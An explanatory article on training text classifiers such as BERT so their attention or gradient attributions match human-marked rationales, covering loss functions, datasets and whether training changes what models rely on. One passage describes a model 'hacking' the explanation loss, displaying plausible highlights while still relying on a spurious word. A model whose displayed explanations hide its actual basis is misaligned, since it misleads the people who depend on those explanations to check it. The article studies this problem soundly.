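# Training text classifiers on human rationales: does it change what the model relies on or only what it displays?

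## What does it mean to train a text classifier on human rationales?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews. Developers train one on thousands of example texts, each with its correct label. For example, the sentence "the plot is dull and lifeless" is labelled negative. A reader can add the reason for that label by marking the words "dull" and "lifeless". Researchers call the marked words a rationale, or sometimes a highlight. Explanation regularisation is a way of training a classifier on both labels and rationales, so that an explanation computed from the model, such as a score for each word, comes to resemble the human marks. Researchers disagree about whether the model then relies on those words to decide or only displays them in its explanation.

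The idea predates the neural networks it is now tested on. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, argued that rationales ease what they called the "credit assignment" problem. Any of a text's many features might account for its label, and learning which ones do takes many examples. If most training sentences containing "plot" happen to be negative, the labels alone give a classifier no reason to prefer "dull" to "plot", but an annotator's marks hint at which word matters.

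Zaidan and colleagues used a support vector machine, in this case a linear classifier with one weight for each word in its vocabulary. They made copies of each marked review with a rationale cut out, and required the classifier to be less confident of the label on each copy than on the original. This requirement applies to the classifier's output, so changing only a displayed explanation cannot satisfy it. Explanation regularisation of neural networks applies the requirement to an explanation instead, which raises the doubt about whether training changes what the model relies on or only what it displays.

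### How the classifier reads a sentence

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or one of its relatives. These models are encoders, which turn a text into vectors (lists of numbers) that a small classifier on top can use. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Lifeless" might stay whole or become "life" and "less", but for simplicity this example treats each of the six words as one token. Each token starts with its own vector. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and at each layer every vector takes in information from the others. The resulting vector for each token is called a contextualised representation. After a few layers, the vector for "plot" also holds information about "dull".

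BERT also adds a token that stands for no word, the classification token (CLS), to the front of every text. Each layer updates this token's vector with information from the rest of the text. After the last layer, a classifier uses that vector alone to compute a probability for each label.

Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions. To update the vector at one position, a layer computes a weighted average over the vectors at all positions. The attention weights are the weights in that average, and they sum to 1. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units known as heads, so a single sentence yields a great many weights. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, note that researchers usually supervise the weights that run from the CLS position to the words, and that they agree much less about which layers and heads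 to choose. With the last layer and an average over its heads, the example might come out like this (the numbers are invented, and leave out the special tokens):

| the | plot | is | dull | and | lifeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The 0.40 is a weight on the vector at the position of "plot", and by the last layer that vector may also contain a good deal of information from "dull". We therefore can't conclude from the weight that this model bases its answer mostly on "plot". In *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) say this mixing is a likely reason why attention weights do not generally explain predictions faithfully.

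Attention is one way to get an attribution, a score for each input token that is meant to measure how much the token contributed to the prediction. Gradient-based methods measure how much the output would change if the token's initial vector changed slightly. Perturbation-based methods remove or alter the token and measure how the output changes. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, also sort the methods by how much of the network they cover. Attention in the top layer is local because it covers only that layer. Gradients are global, as is attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers.

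### The training objective

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network currently is. Explanation regularisation adds a second term:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The classification loss is the ordinary one, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For the explanation loss, the training program computes an attribution for the model's output on a text and measures the distance between that attribution and the human rationale. The attribution method used here is called guided, and any other method that a researcher applies afterwards as a check is called non-guided. The guided method has to be differentiable, so that training can adjust the parameters through it, and fast enough to run at every step. The weight λ is zero or more, and setting it to zero gives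 ordinary training. Some researchers tune λ and others leave it at 1.

In the example, the annotator's marks form the vector 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. Because attention weights sum to 1, researchers usually rescale the marks to sum to 1 as well, which gives "dull" and "lifeless" a target of 0.5 each and the other words a target of 0. With mean absolute error as the distance, the weights in the table differ from their targets by 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.35, an average of about 0.22. This distance reaches zero when the two marked words each get half the attention. Researchers have also tried several other distances. The method is called attention supervision when the explanation is a set of attention weights. When the explanation is a gradient-based or perturbation-based attribution, the second term is called an attribution penalty.

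The rationales enter training only through this term. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), as in most such work, the model gets only the unmarked text at test time.

Zaidan and colleagues used rationales to try to learn from fewer labelled texts. Herrewijnen and colleagues say the aim now is for a model to use cues like those a person would use, in the hope that it will generalise better and depend less on spurious correlations. These are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, were concerned with a harmful case, in which hate-speech classifiers flag harmless posts because they mention a group that is often the target of abuse. Another hope is that users will more readily accept an explanation that points to "dull" and "lifeless"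 than one that points to "plot".

### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

The first set of hopes is about how the model works, and the last is about what people see. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work uses their distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which in this field usually means how well it agrees with human rationales. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation sensible, and assumes it is the model's actual basis. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in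 that case, because it encourages unfounded trust.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject two ways of testing for faithfulness. People cannot judge it by inspecting explanations, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Human-provided correct answers do not help either, because they reflect what the model *should* have done. In rationale training, the explanation loss optimises agreement with human marks, so a rise in agreement after training is evidence that the optimisation worked but is not, by itself, evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg make much the same point about systems that learn to write out explanations from human examples, since that training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. They expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness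 instead of passing or failing a method.

Plausibility and faithfulness both describe explanations, so we need a third term, reliance, to describe the model. Reliance is the degree to which the model's output depends on given input words, regardless of what any explanation shows. If replacing "plot" with "film" changes the prediction from negative to positive, the model relies on "plot" in that sentence, even if its attention map highlights "dull" and "lifeless".

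Explanation regularisation can lower the explanation loss without changing what the model relies on, because that loss scores only the explanation. Suppose the model has learned that "plot" goes with negative reviews. Training could weaken that dependence, which is the intended result. It could also leave the dependence alone and shift the last layer's attention to the positions of "dull" and "lifeless", after earlier layers have copied information about "plot" into those positions. Both models would have a low explanation loss and a low classification loss. Ferreira and colleagues call the second result "hacking" the loss. The model may also have relied on "dull" and "lifeless" from the start, with attention weights that reflected this poorly. Training would then make the attention weights more accurate without changing the decision, and a plausibility score would not distinguish this case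 from the other two.

### Measuring agreement with the marks

Three plausibility scores recur in the experiments. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen rationale token has a higher score than a randomly chosen token outside the rationale. The example has two marked words and four unmarked ones, which makes eight pairs. "Dull" at 0.20 and "lifeless" at 0.15 each score higher than three of the unmarked words and lower than "plot", so the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. A random ranking would average 0.5. Many papers report AUC multiplied by 100. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that put 0.17 on each marked word and 0.165 on each of the others would get a perfect 1.0 even though its attention was spread almost evenly.

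Token F1 applies to explanations that select words outright. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected words that the annotator marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the explanation selected). If an explanation selects "dull and lifeless" and the annotator marked only two of those words, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.8.

IoU F1 compares whole spans, which are unbroken runs of tokens. The IoU (intersection over union) of two spans is the number of tokens they share divided by the number that either one covers. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected span as a match if its IoU with some human span exceeds 0.5, and compute F1 from the matches. The selection "dull and lifeless" is a single span of three tokens. Its IoU is 1/3 with each of the human spans, "dull" and "lifeless", so there is no match, and the extra "and" brings IoU F1 down to 0.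 The same selection has a token F1 of 0.8.

All three scores compare an explanation with an annotator's marks, and none of them uses the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues state that such agreement does not establish that the model relied on the words in the explanation. To test reliance, they propose separate measures based on how much the predicted label's probability falls when words are deleted.

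### Where the rationales come from

Four English datasets supply much of the evidence.

| Dataset | Texts | Source of the marks | Share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 2,000 film reviews | one of the dataset's authors, for 1,800 reviews | 11% |
| SST | 9,620 review snippets | derived from sentiment ratings of phrases | 35% or 46% |
| e-SNLI | about 570,000 sentence pairs | 6,325 crowd workers | 18% to 25% |
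| HateXplain | 20,148 social media posts | crowd workers, two or three per marked post | 19% |

Zaidan and colleagues built the movie review dataset. The reviews average about 774 tokens, and the annotator marked an average of 8.55 passages in each. For most of the annotators whom the team timed, marking reasons as well as the label took about twice as long as giving the label alone. Zaidan and Eisner (2008) explain in *Modeling Annotators* that they had people mark text rather than the features of a particular classifier because annotators then don't need to know how the classifier works, and others can reuse the marks with a different one. Herrewijnen and colleagues, for example, train BERT on marks that Zaidan's team collected for a linear model. The guidelines did not require annotators to mark everything, however, so an unmarked phrase in these reviews may be good evidence. A loss that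 pushes weight onto the marked words still treats that phrase as irrelevant.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, consists of short snippets from film reviews, with a sentiment rating for every phrase in each snippet's grammatical tree. Nobody marked reasons for the overall label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) derives rationales from the ratings by working down from the whole snippet and keeping a phrase if its sentiment is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. If raters found "dull and lifeless" more negative than either adjective alone, this rule would keep the "and" too. It can even keep an entire snippet. The paper reports that the rationales cover 34.6% of the words, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) follows the same procedure and reports 46%, so the shares in the table are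 best read as rough.

The third dataset is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (labelled "neutral"). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and wrote a one-sentence explanation. One worker marked each training pair, and three marked each validation or test pair.

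Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model gets 67% of the labels right when it sees only the hypothesis, even though the task requires both sentences. This suggests that the sentence pairs contain spurious correlations. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for instance, appear mostly in contradictions. The highlighting rules also made the highlights differ by label. Workers had to mark at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction, and for neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis. Carton and colleagues find that the marks cover close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones. Estimates of the share of words marked across all pairs range from 18%, in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), to Carton and colleagues' 25.2%.

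For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues collected posts from Twitter and from Gab, another social network, and had three Mechanical Turk workers label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers also marked the words that justified the label, about 5.5 tokens per post, where the average post has 23.4. Researchers still train on these marks. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) does so, though it also questions many of the labels. Normal posts have no marks, because no particular word makes a post normal. Attention weights must still sum to 1, so Mathew and colleagues set the target for a normal post to equal attention on every word.

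## How is attention trained to match the highlighted words?

Attention supervision requires choosing which attention weights to train, what target to build from the annotator's marks, how to measure the distance between the weights and the target, and how much that distance should count relative to the classification loss.

### Choosing the attention weights

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the CLS position alone has 144 sets of attention weights over a sentence. Many researchers supervise only the last layer's attention, because the classifier reads the CLS vector straight after that layer. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which compares design choices in explanation regularisation, takes this approach, as do Herrewijnen and colleagues, who average the layer's heads. Others train every head in every layer. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei tried several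 subsets of heads in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* and got their largest accuracy gains from supervising just three heads. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen and colleagues propose Supervised Rational Attention, which trains only head 7 of layer 8 (both counted from 0).

The choice of head or layer seems to have little effect on agreement with the annotators' marks. IoU F1 stayed between 0.528 and 0.551 when Eilertsen and colleagues trained each of layer 8's heads in turn, and between 0.523 and 0.541 when they trained the average over a layer's heads, for each of the top six layers. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried attention rollout and an average of three heads, and saw no significant change in their results. Since nearly any head can learn the annotators' pattern,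 there is little reason to think that the model made its decision in the one chosen for training.

The explanation loss also does not directly constrain the heads outside the chosen set. Averaging attention over heads only partly helps, because a single head has little effect on the average. If eleven heads divide their attention between "dull" and "lifeless" and the twelfth puts all of its attention on "plot", the average weight on "plot" is only 0.083.

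CLS also attends to special tokens, including itself. In one Portuguese post, Eilertsen and colleagues' unsupervised baseline put 0.633 of its attention weight on the CLS token. Special tokens are never part of a rationale, so their target is zero, and a model can lower its loss by moving weight off them. Some of the early improvement may therefore come without any change in how the model ranks the words.

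### Turning marks into a target

The simplest way to turn the marks into a target is the rescaling described earlier, which gives "dull" and "lifeless" 0.5 each. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) used this uniform target in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

The other common conversion is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum. It turns 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0.288 for each marked word and 0.106 for each unmarked word, so the four unmarked words together receive 42% of the target.

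The share of a softmax target's weight that falls on unmarked words grows with the length of the text. In the movie reviews as Herrewijnen and colleagues prepared them, an average review has 489 tokens, of which 33 are marked. A softmax target for such a review puts only about 16% of the weight on the marked words, so a model that matched it perfectly would still put about 84% of its attention on the unmarked ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues use softmax targets, which on long reviews direct attention to the marked words much less strongly than uniform targets would.

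A setting called the temperature can sharpen the softmax. For example, dividing the marks by a temperature of 0.2 before the softmax raises the target for each marked word in the six-word sentence from 0.288 to 0.493. Mathew and colleagues average the marks of several annotators and apply a softmax with a temperature, so a word that everyone marked gets a higher target than a word that only one person marked. Eilertsen and colleagues instead keep a word if at least half of the annotators who gave rationales marked it. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-implement Supervised Rational Attention with several targets, including the union of all the annotators' marks and a graded version that preserves their disagreement.

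Softmax is sometimes applied to the model's attention too. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026), which uses attention supervision for evidence retrieval, averages the last layer's attention heads and applies another softmax to the result. The averaged weights already lie between 0 and 1, so after a plain softmax no token can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, however concentrated the original attention was.

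Texts with no highlighted words need a separate rule. Zhong and colleagues set a uniform attention target over all the words when a sentence expresses no sentiment between the two entities, much as Mathew and colleagues do for normal posts. Eilertsen and colleagues leave out the explanation loss for normal posts, so the model's attention on those posts has no target to match.

### Measuring the mismatch

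Suppose that partway through training, the attention weights on the six words of "the plot is dull and lifeless" are 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. In the formulas below, aᵢ is the attention on word i, tᵢ is its uniform target, n is the number of words, and m is the largest weight on any unmarked word (here 0.20, on "plot").

| Loss | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)² | 0.033 |
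| Mean absolute error | (1/n) Σ abs(aᵢ − tᵢ) | 0.167 |
| KL divergence | Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ / aᵢ) | 0.714 |
| Order loss | Σ over marked words of [min(aᵢ/m − 1, 0)]² | 0 |
| Attention mass | (1/n) Σ over unmarked words of aᵢ | 0.083 |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Words with a target of zero contribute nothing to the sum, so the calculation is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.714 nats. Unmarked words still affect the result indirectly, because any weight on them leaves less for the marked words. Joshi and colleagues also divide by n, which would give 0.119. Mathew and colleagues use cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the target, so it trains the model in the same way.

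Muscato and colleagues also test an inverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions in the formula to give Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / tᵢ). This is infinite if the model gives any attention to a word whose target is zero, so it needs a target without zeros, such as the softmax one.

The order loss depends only on how the marked words compare with the unmarked word that has the highest weight. It's zero here because "dull" has a higher weight than "plot" and "lifeless" has the same weight as "plot". With the weights from the previous section's example, where "plot" had 0.40, it would be 0.64. Joshi and colleagues recommend the order loss for noisy rationales because it doesn't force every marked word towards a high score.

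In the example, the mean absolute error is exactly twice the attention mass. This happens whenever no marked word exceeds its target, because the shortfall on the marked words then equals the weight on the unmarked ones. In such cases, neither loss depends on how the weight is split among the marked words. Attention mass never depends on this split, so a model can bring it to zero by attending only to the marked word "dull". Herrewijnen and colleagues adapted this loss from earlier work that used it to keep attention away from informative words.

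To see how a loss changes the weights, we need its gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input. An attention head first computes a raw score sᵢ for each word and then applies a softmax, so

ln aᵢ = sᵢ − ln Σ exp(sⱼ)

Substituting this into the KL formula, and using the fact that the targets sum to 1, gives

KL = Σ tᵢ ln tᵢ − Σ tᵢ sᵢ + ln Σ exp(sⱼ)

The first term is constant. The derivative of the second with respect to sⱼ is −tⱼ, and the derivative of the third is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is aⱼ. Therefore

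∂KL/∂sⱼ = aⱼ − tⱼ

The gradient for each score is attention minus target, which gives 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, −0.20, 0.10 and −0.30 in the example. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so it raises the score for "lifeless" the most and lowers the score for "plot" the most. If the program could change the scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the attention on "lifeless" from 0.20 to 0.25 and lower the attention on "plot" from 0.20 to 0.15, and the KL divergence would fall from 0.714 to 0.533. In a real network the scores depend on the vectors at CLS and at each word, so the program has to change the parameters of that layer and the layers below it. The model's prediction doesn't appear in this gradient.

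For mean squared error the same steps give

(2/n) × aⱼ × [(aⱼ − tⱼ) − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − tᵢ)]

The extra factor aⱼ makes the gradient proportional to the attention a word already has. For "lifeless" the gradient is −0.017, eighteen times weaker than under KL divergence. If a marked word had almost no attention, its gradient would be almost zero under squared error but nearly full strength under KL divergence. Both formulas are for a single head; averaging over heads makes them more complicated.

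### A target the model cannot reach

Supervised Rational Attention uses the raw marks as the target, without converting them. Eilertsen and colleagues rescale the attention to sum to 1 over the non-padding tokens and compute its mean squared error against the marks. The target for the example is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. No attention pattern can match it, because two weights that sum to at most 1 can't both equal 1.

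How low can this loss go? Let k be the number of marked words, rᵢ the raw mark on word i, and U the total attention on unmarked words. Expanding the squares for the raw marks and for the uniform target gives

Σ (aᵢ − rᵢ)² = Σ aᵢ² − 2(1 − U) + k

Σ (aᵢ − tᵢ)² = Σ aᵢ² − (2/k)(1 − U) + 1/k

Subtracting the second line from the first and dividing by n gives

mask loss = mean squared error + [2(k − 1)/(kn)] × U + (k − 1)²/(kn)

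where the mean squared error is the ordinary one, against the uniform target. The first two terms cannot be negative, and both are zero when the marked words share all the attention equally. So the loss cannot fall below (k − 1)²/(kn), and it reaches that floor at uniform attention on the marked words, the same pattern that minimises the ordinary version. In the example the three terms are 0.033, 0.083 and 0.083, for a total of 0.200, and the floor is 0.083. A HateXplain post of average length, with 5.5 marked tokens out of 23.4, has a floor of about 0.16.

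The floor is a constant, so it doesn't affect training, although a researcher watching the loss might mistake it for a failure to learn. The middle term is a multiple of the attention mass, and it adds pressure to move weight onto the marked words but not to spread it evenly among them. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) also uses squared error between normalised attention and a rationale mask, in this case one that marks the words expressing a moral sentiment.

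### Setting the weight of the explanation loss

These losses differ greatly in size and respond differently to the length of a text. For a text of n words, k of them marked, the target can be uniform over the marked words. If a model then spreads its attention evenly over all n words, its KL divergence is ln(n/k) and its mean squared error is (1/k − 1/n)/n.

| Text | KL divergence | Mean squared error |
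|---|---|---|
| 6 words, 2 marked | 1.10 | 0.056 |
| 489 tokens, 33 marked | 2.70 | 0.000058 |

Squared error is nearly a thousand times smaller for the long review than for the short sentence, while the other loss more than doubles. A λ that works for squared error on short posts could therefore amount to no supervision on long reviews.

Herrewijnen and colleagues measured both losses on an untrained model and scaled the explanation loss until the two were equal. For BERT on the movie reviews, the scaling factor was 0.42 for attention mass, 749 for KL divergence and about 54 million for mean squared error. On SST's short snippets, the factor for mean squared error was about 1.5 million. They then searched for the best λ between 0.1 and 100.

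Even after this balancing, the chosen λ varied widely between training set sizes. For squared error on the reviews, it fell from 61 with 100 training texts to 0.1 with all 1,472. For KL divergence, it was 7.6 with 100 texts, 0.28 with 500 and 11.2 with the full set. Each search had only 20 trials, so some of this variation is probably noise. The search also picked whichever λ gave the best classification score, and that value can be so low that the model barely follows the marks.

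Classification scores may give little guidance on which weight to use. Eilertsen and colleagues use a weight of 10, but in their tests on HateXplain, a weight of 0.05 was enough to raise IoU F1 from 0.019 to 0.397. Macro F1 for classification stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 at every weight up to 100.

The scale problem also makes the losses harder to compare. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues set λ to 1 for every loss and found significant gains on unfamiliar data only with mean absolute error. Since a λ of 1 gives each loss a different effective weight, we can't tell how much of that advantage comes from the formula rather than the weight.

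The average explanation loss also depends on the proportion of training texts that have rationales. If an annotator has marked only a tenth of the texts, the average is about a tenth of what it would be if all of them were marked. Zhong and colleagues compensate by dividing the loss on each marked text by the fraction of texts they sampled for marking.

### Do people prefer the trained explanations?

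In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) reported an early experiment in which human judges evaluated supervised attention. They trained two classifiers on the 1,800 marked movie reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had collected. Both used a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, to turn each sentence into a vector, then classified the review from a weighted sum of those vectors. One classifier weighted each sentence by the predicted probability that it belonged to a rationale, which the model learned from the human marks. The other learned its attention weights from the labels alone.

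For each test review, workers on Mechanical Turk saw the classification and two copies of the text. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one of the two models weighted most heavily. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the classification, or answered that the two were equal. Strout and colleagues used only the 166 of 200 reviews that both models had classified correctly. They discarded answers from workers who failed a control question, and required at least two of the remaining workers to agree.

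The workers preferred the supervised model's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the unsupervised model's for 20%, and judged them equal for 36%. The unsupervised model's sentences still beat three randomly chosen ones by 57% to 16%. The paper's examples suggest that supervision helped because the unsupervised model often highlighted plot summary, while the supervised one chose opinions, such as praise for the performances.

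This is good evidence of plausibility, but it does not test reliance. The workers judged whether the sentences supported the label, and they would have given the same answers if a program with no connection to the classifier had picked the same sentences. This network's design does make a link between weights and reliance more likely than in BERT. It encodes each sentence separately, so a sentence with zero weight contributes nothing to the prediction. But Strout and colleagues never removed or changed a sentence to see whether the prediction would change.

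Strout and colleagues also looked at reviews that both models got wrong. The supervised model tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the unsupervised model more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. They considered the sample too small for a conclusion, but a user checking for errors might well prefer the second kind of highlight.

### Replacing the human target halfway through

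Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, use human marks only in the first stage of training. Three annotators per language marked the words that make a post hateful in Hindi, Telugu and English. In this stage, they train a multilingual encoder for three epochs (passes through the training data), with a weight of 0.3 on the explanation loss and 0.7 on the classification loss.

In their formula, attention is a softmax over the dot products between each token's vector and the CLS vector, so it measures how similar the two are. It is not the set of weights that moves information between positions. Training it pulls the CLS vector and the vectors of marked words towards each other. The loss is cross-entropy against the raw marks, Σ −ln aᵢ over the k marked words, and it too has a floor, k ln k. In the six-word example, the loss would be 2.81 and the floor 1.39. The program sums over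 the marked words without averaging, so posts with more marks count for more and posts without marks contribute nothing.

In the second stage, the target comes from the model itself. Rehman and colleagues score each word by comparing the model's output on the whole text with its output on the word alone and on every pair and triple that contains it. Single words get a weight of 0.5, pairs 0.3 and triples 0.2. The five highest-scoring words become the new target, or the top half if the text has fewer than ten words.

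The published formula is ambiguous about what text the model runs on when it scores a word, pair or triple. Read literally, it runs the model on those words alone and gives them a high score when the output differs from the output on the full text. That would favour "the", which carries little meaning by itself, over "dull", which might be enough to reproduce the prediction. Rehman and colleagues call the difference a "logit drop", a name that would fit better if the model ran on the text with those words removed. They also report inconsistent weights for the explanation loss in this stage. The description of the method gives 0.7 for Hindi and 0.6 for the other two languages, but the sensitivity analysis gives 0.7 for Telugu and 0.6 for Hindi and English.

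The full scheme was 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate in each language than the same encoder trained on human rationales alone, and dropping either stage lowered performance. Rehman and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so it's hard to say how reliable such small gains are. Agreement with the human marks also improved, but the final explanation includes words chosen by Llama 3.1, a large language model, so this improvement can't be attributed to training alone.

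Ordinary attention supervision trains the model to attend to the words a person would use. The second stage instead uses a target computed from the model's own outputs, which is meant to pick out the words that already affect its prediction. Training towards this target could make the displayed scores more faithful even if the model's reliance on each word stayed the same.

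## How are other attributions trained to respect human rationales?

Attention supervision changes weights inside the network, and its gradient doesn't involve the prediction. An attribution penalty uses a score computed from the model's output, such as how much the output changes when a word's vector changes. To lower the penalty, training has to change how the output responds to that word, at least for small changes around the training texts. Whether this changes what the model relies on depends on the attribution.

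### Shrinking the gradients of irrelevant words

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained classifiers to minimise this loss:

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ ln ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the classification loss, where yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct label for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives label k. The middle term is the explanation loss. An annotator or a rule sets Aₙⱼ to 1 if input j is irrelevant in example n, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative, called the input gradient, is the rate at which the summed log-probabilities change as input j changes. Squaring it penalises changes in either direction. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters θᵢ.

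With text, the mask would cover every number in an irrelevant word's vector. Suppose for simplicity that each word of "the plot is dull and lifeless" had only one number, and that the gradients were 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If every word outside the rationale counts as irrelevant, the penalty leaves out "dull" and "lifeless". Before weighting, it is 0.1² + 0.8² + 0² + 0.2², or 0.69, nearly all of it from "plot".

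The sum over labels looks odd, but it has a useful effect. With two labels, let p be the probability of the first and z the difference between their raw scores. Then

∂(ln p + ln(1 − p))/∂x = (1 − 2p) × ∂z/∂x

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂x

If the model is 99% confident, the factor in front of ∂z/∂x is −0.98 in the first line and about 0.01 in the second. A penalty on the plain probability would almost vanish on confidently classified texts, while the summed version stays near full strength. But the summed version falls to zero at p = 0.5, where the model is undecided. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best in practice.

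They chose to shrink irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging relevant ones because a relevant input can correctly have a small gradient when the model is confident. Nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. They advise against choosing λ₁ by validation accuracy, since validation data usually contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Instead, they raise λ₁ until the classification and explanation losses are about equal.

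Their clearest result comes from images of handwritten digits. They added a grey patch whose shade revealed the digit in training but was random at test time. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. Penalising gradients on the patch restored accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on unaltered digits. They did not test the penalty with annotations on text. Their text dataset had none, so they used it to compare gradients with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.

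### The cost of a gradient of a gradient

Ordinary training runs backward through the network once per step to find how the loss changes with each parameter. Here the loss includes a penalty on the input gradient, so the program must run backward to the inputs to compute the penalty, then differentiate that calculation with respect to the parameters. For a model with a single weight w and the score w × x, the input gradient is w, the penalty is w² and its derivative is 2w, so the penalty pushes w toward zero. In a deep network, the input gradient combines weights and slopes from every layer, and the program must keep them in memory.

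Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, say that this more than doubles memory use, even for the simplest gradient-based method. In their test on a small digit classifier, Ross and colleagues' penalty raised the time per epoch from 4.7 to 11.2 seconds and memory use by about 70%.

### What a zero gradient means

A zero gradient means that a very small change to the input at this point would have no first-order effect on the output, but deleting the word could still change the output.

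Suppose x is the strength of the input from "plot", with x = 1 when the word is present and x = 0 when it is absent. The model's score for "negative" is 8 × min(x, 0.5) − 2, so it rises until x reaches 0.5 and is flat after that. With "plot" present, the gradient is zero for both the probability and its logarithm, so the penalty is zero. Yet removing the word would lower the probability of "negative" from 0.88 to 0.12. A model could therefore incur no penalty on this text and still rely on "plot". The gradient also may not be zero in another text, where the same word may fall on the steep part of the curve.

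### Rewarding the marked words

Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Learning*, apply pressure to the marked words instead. Their explanation loss is

Σᵢ max(0, −Zᵢ × Gᵢ)

where Zᵢ is 1 for a marked word and 0 for any other, and Gᵢ is the gradient of the model's prediction, summed over the numbers in the word's vector. The loss is above zero only when a marked word has a negative gradient. Unmarked words never enter it. They argue that it is often unrealistic to declare any word in a text completely irrelevant, even a common function word, while people can fairly easily point to words that support a label.

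This loss is easy to satisfy: a marked word with a gradient of 0.001 is enough, even if "plot" has a gradient a thousand times larger. A positive sum also does not guarantee that the word supports the label. If a word's vector is (−1, −1) and the gradient is (1, 1), the sum is 2, but replacing the vector with zeros would raise the output by about 2.

Ghaeini and colleagues had no human rationales, so they simulated them. In one task, a small convolutional network decided whether a sentence mentioned an event, and the marked words were the event's triggers, such as "attack". In the other, the network decided whether a sentence contained the word missing from a query, and the marked word was the answer. They deleted the marked words and measured the relative fall in the true positive rate, the share of positive examples that the model identifies.

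| Dataset | Marked words with a positive gradient | Fall in true positive rate after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (events) | 61.6% → 99.3% | 32.6% → 40.9% |
| ERE (events) | 51.6% → 99.8% | 15.4% → 19.1% |
| CBT (named entities) | 52.3% → 98.2% | 60.4% → 61.8% |
| CBT (common nouns) | 47.8% → 99.1% | 57.4% → 60.4% |

In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the explanation loss. With the explanation loss, almost every marked word ended up with a positive gradient. The effect of deleting those words also grew on all four datasets, but by only 1 to 8 percentage points, so reliance on them increased much less than the near-perfect gradient scores might suggest. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.5 points.

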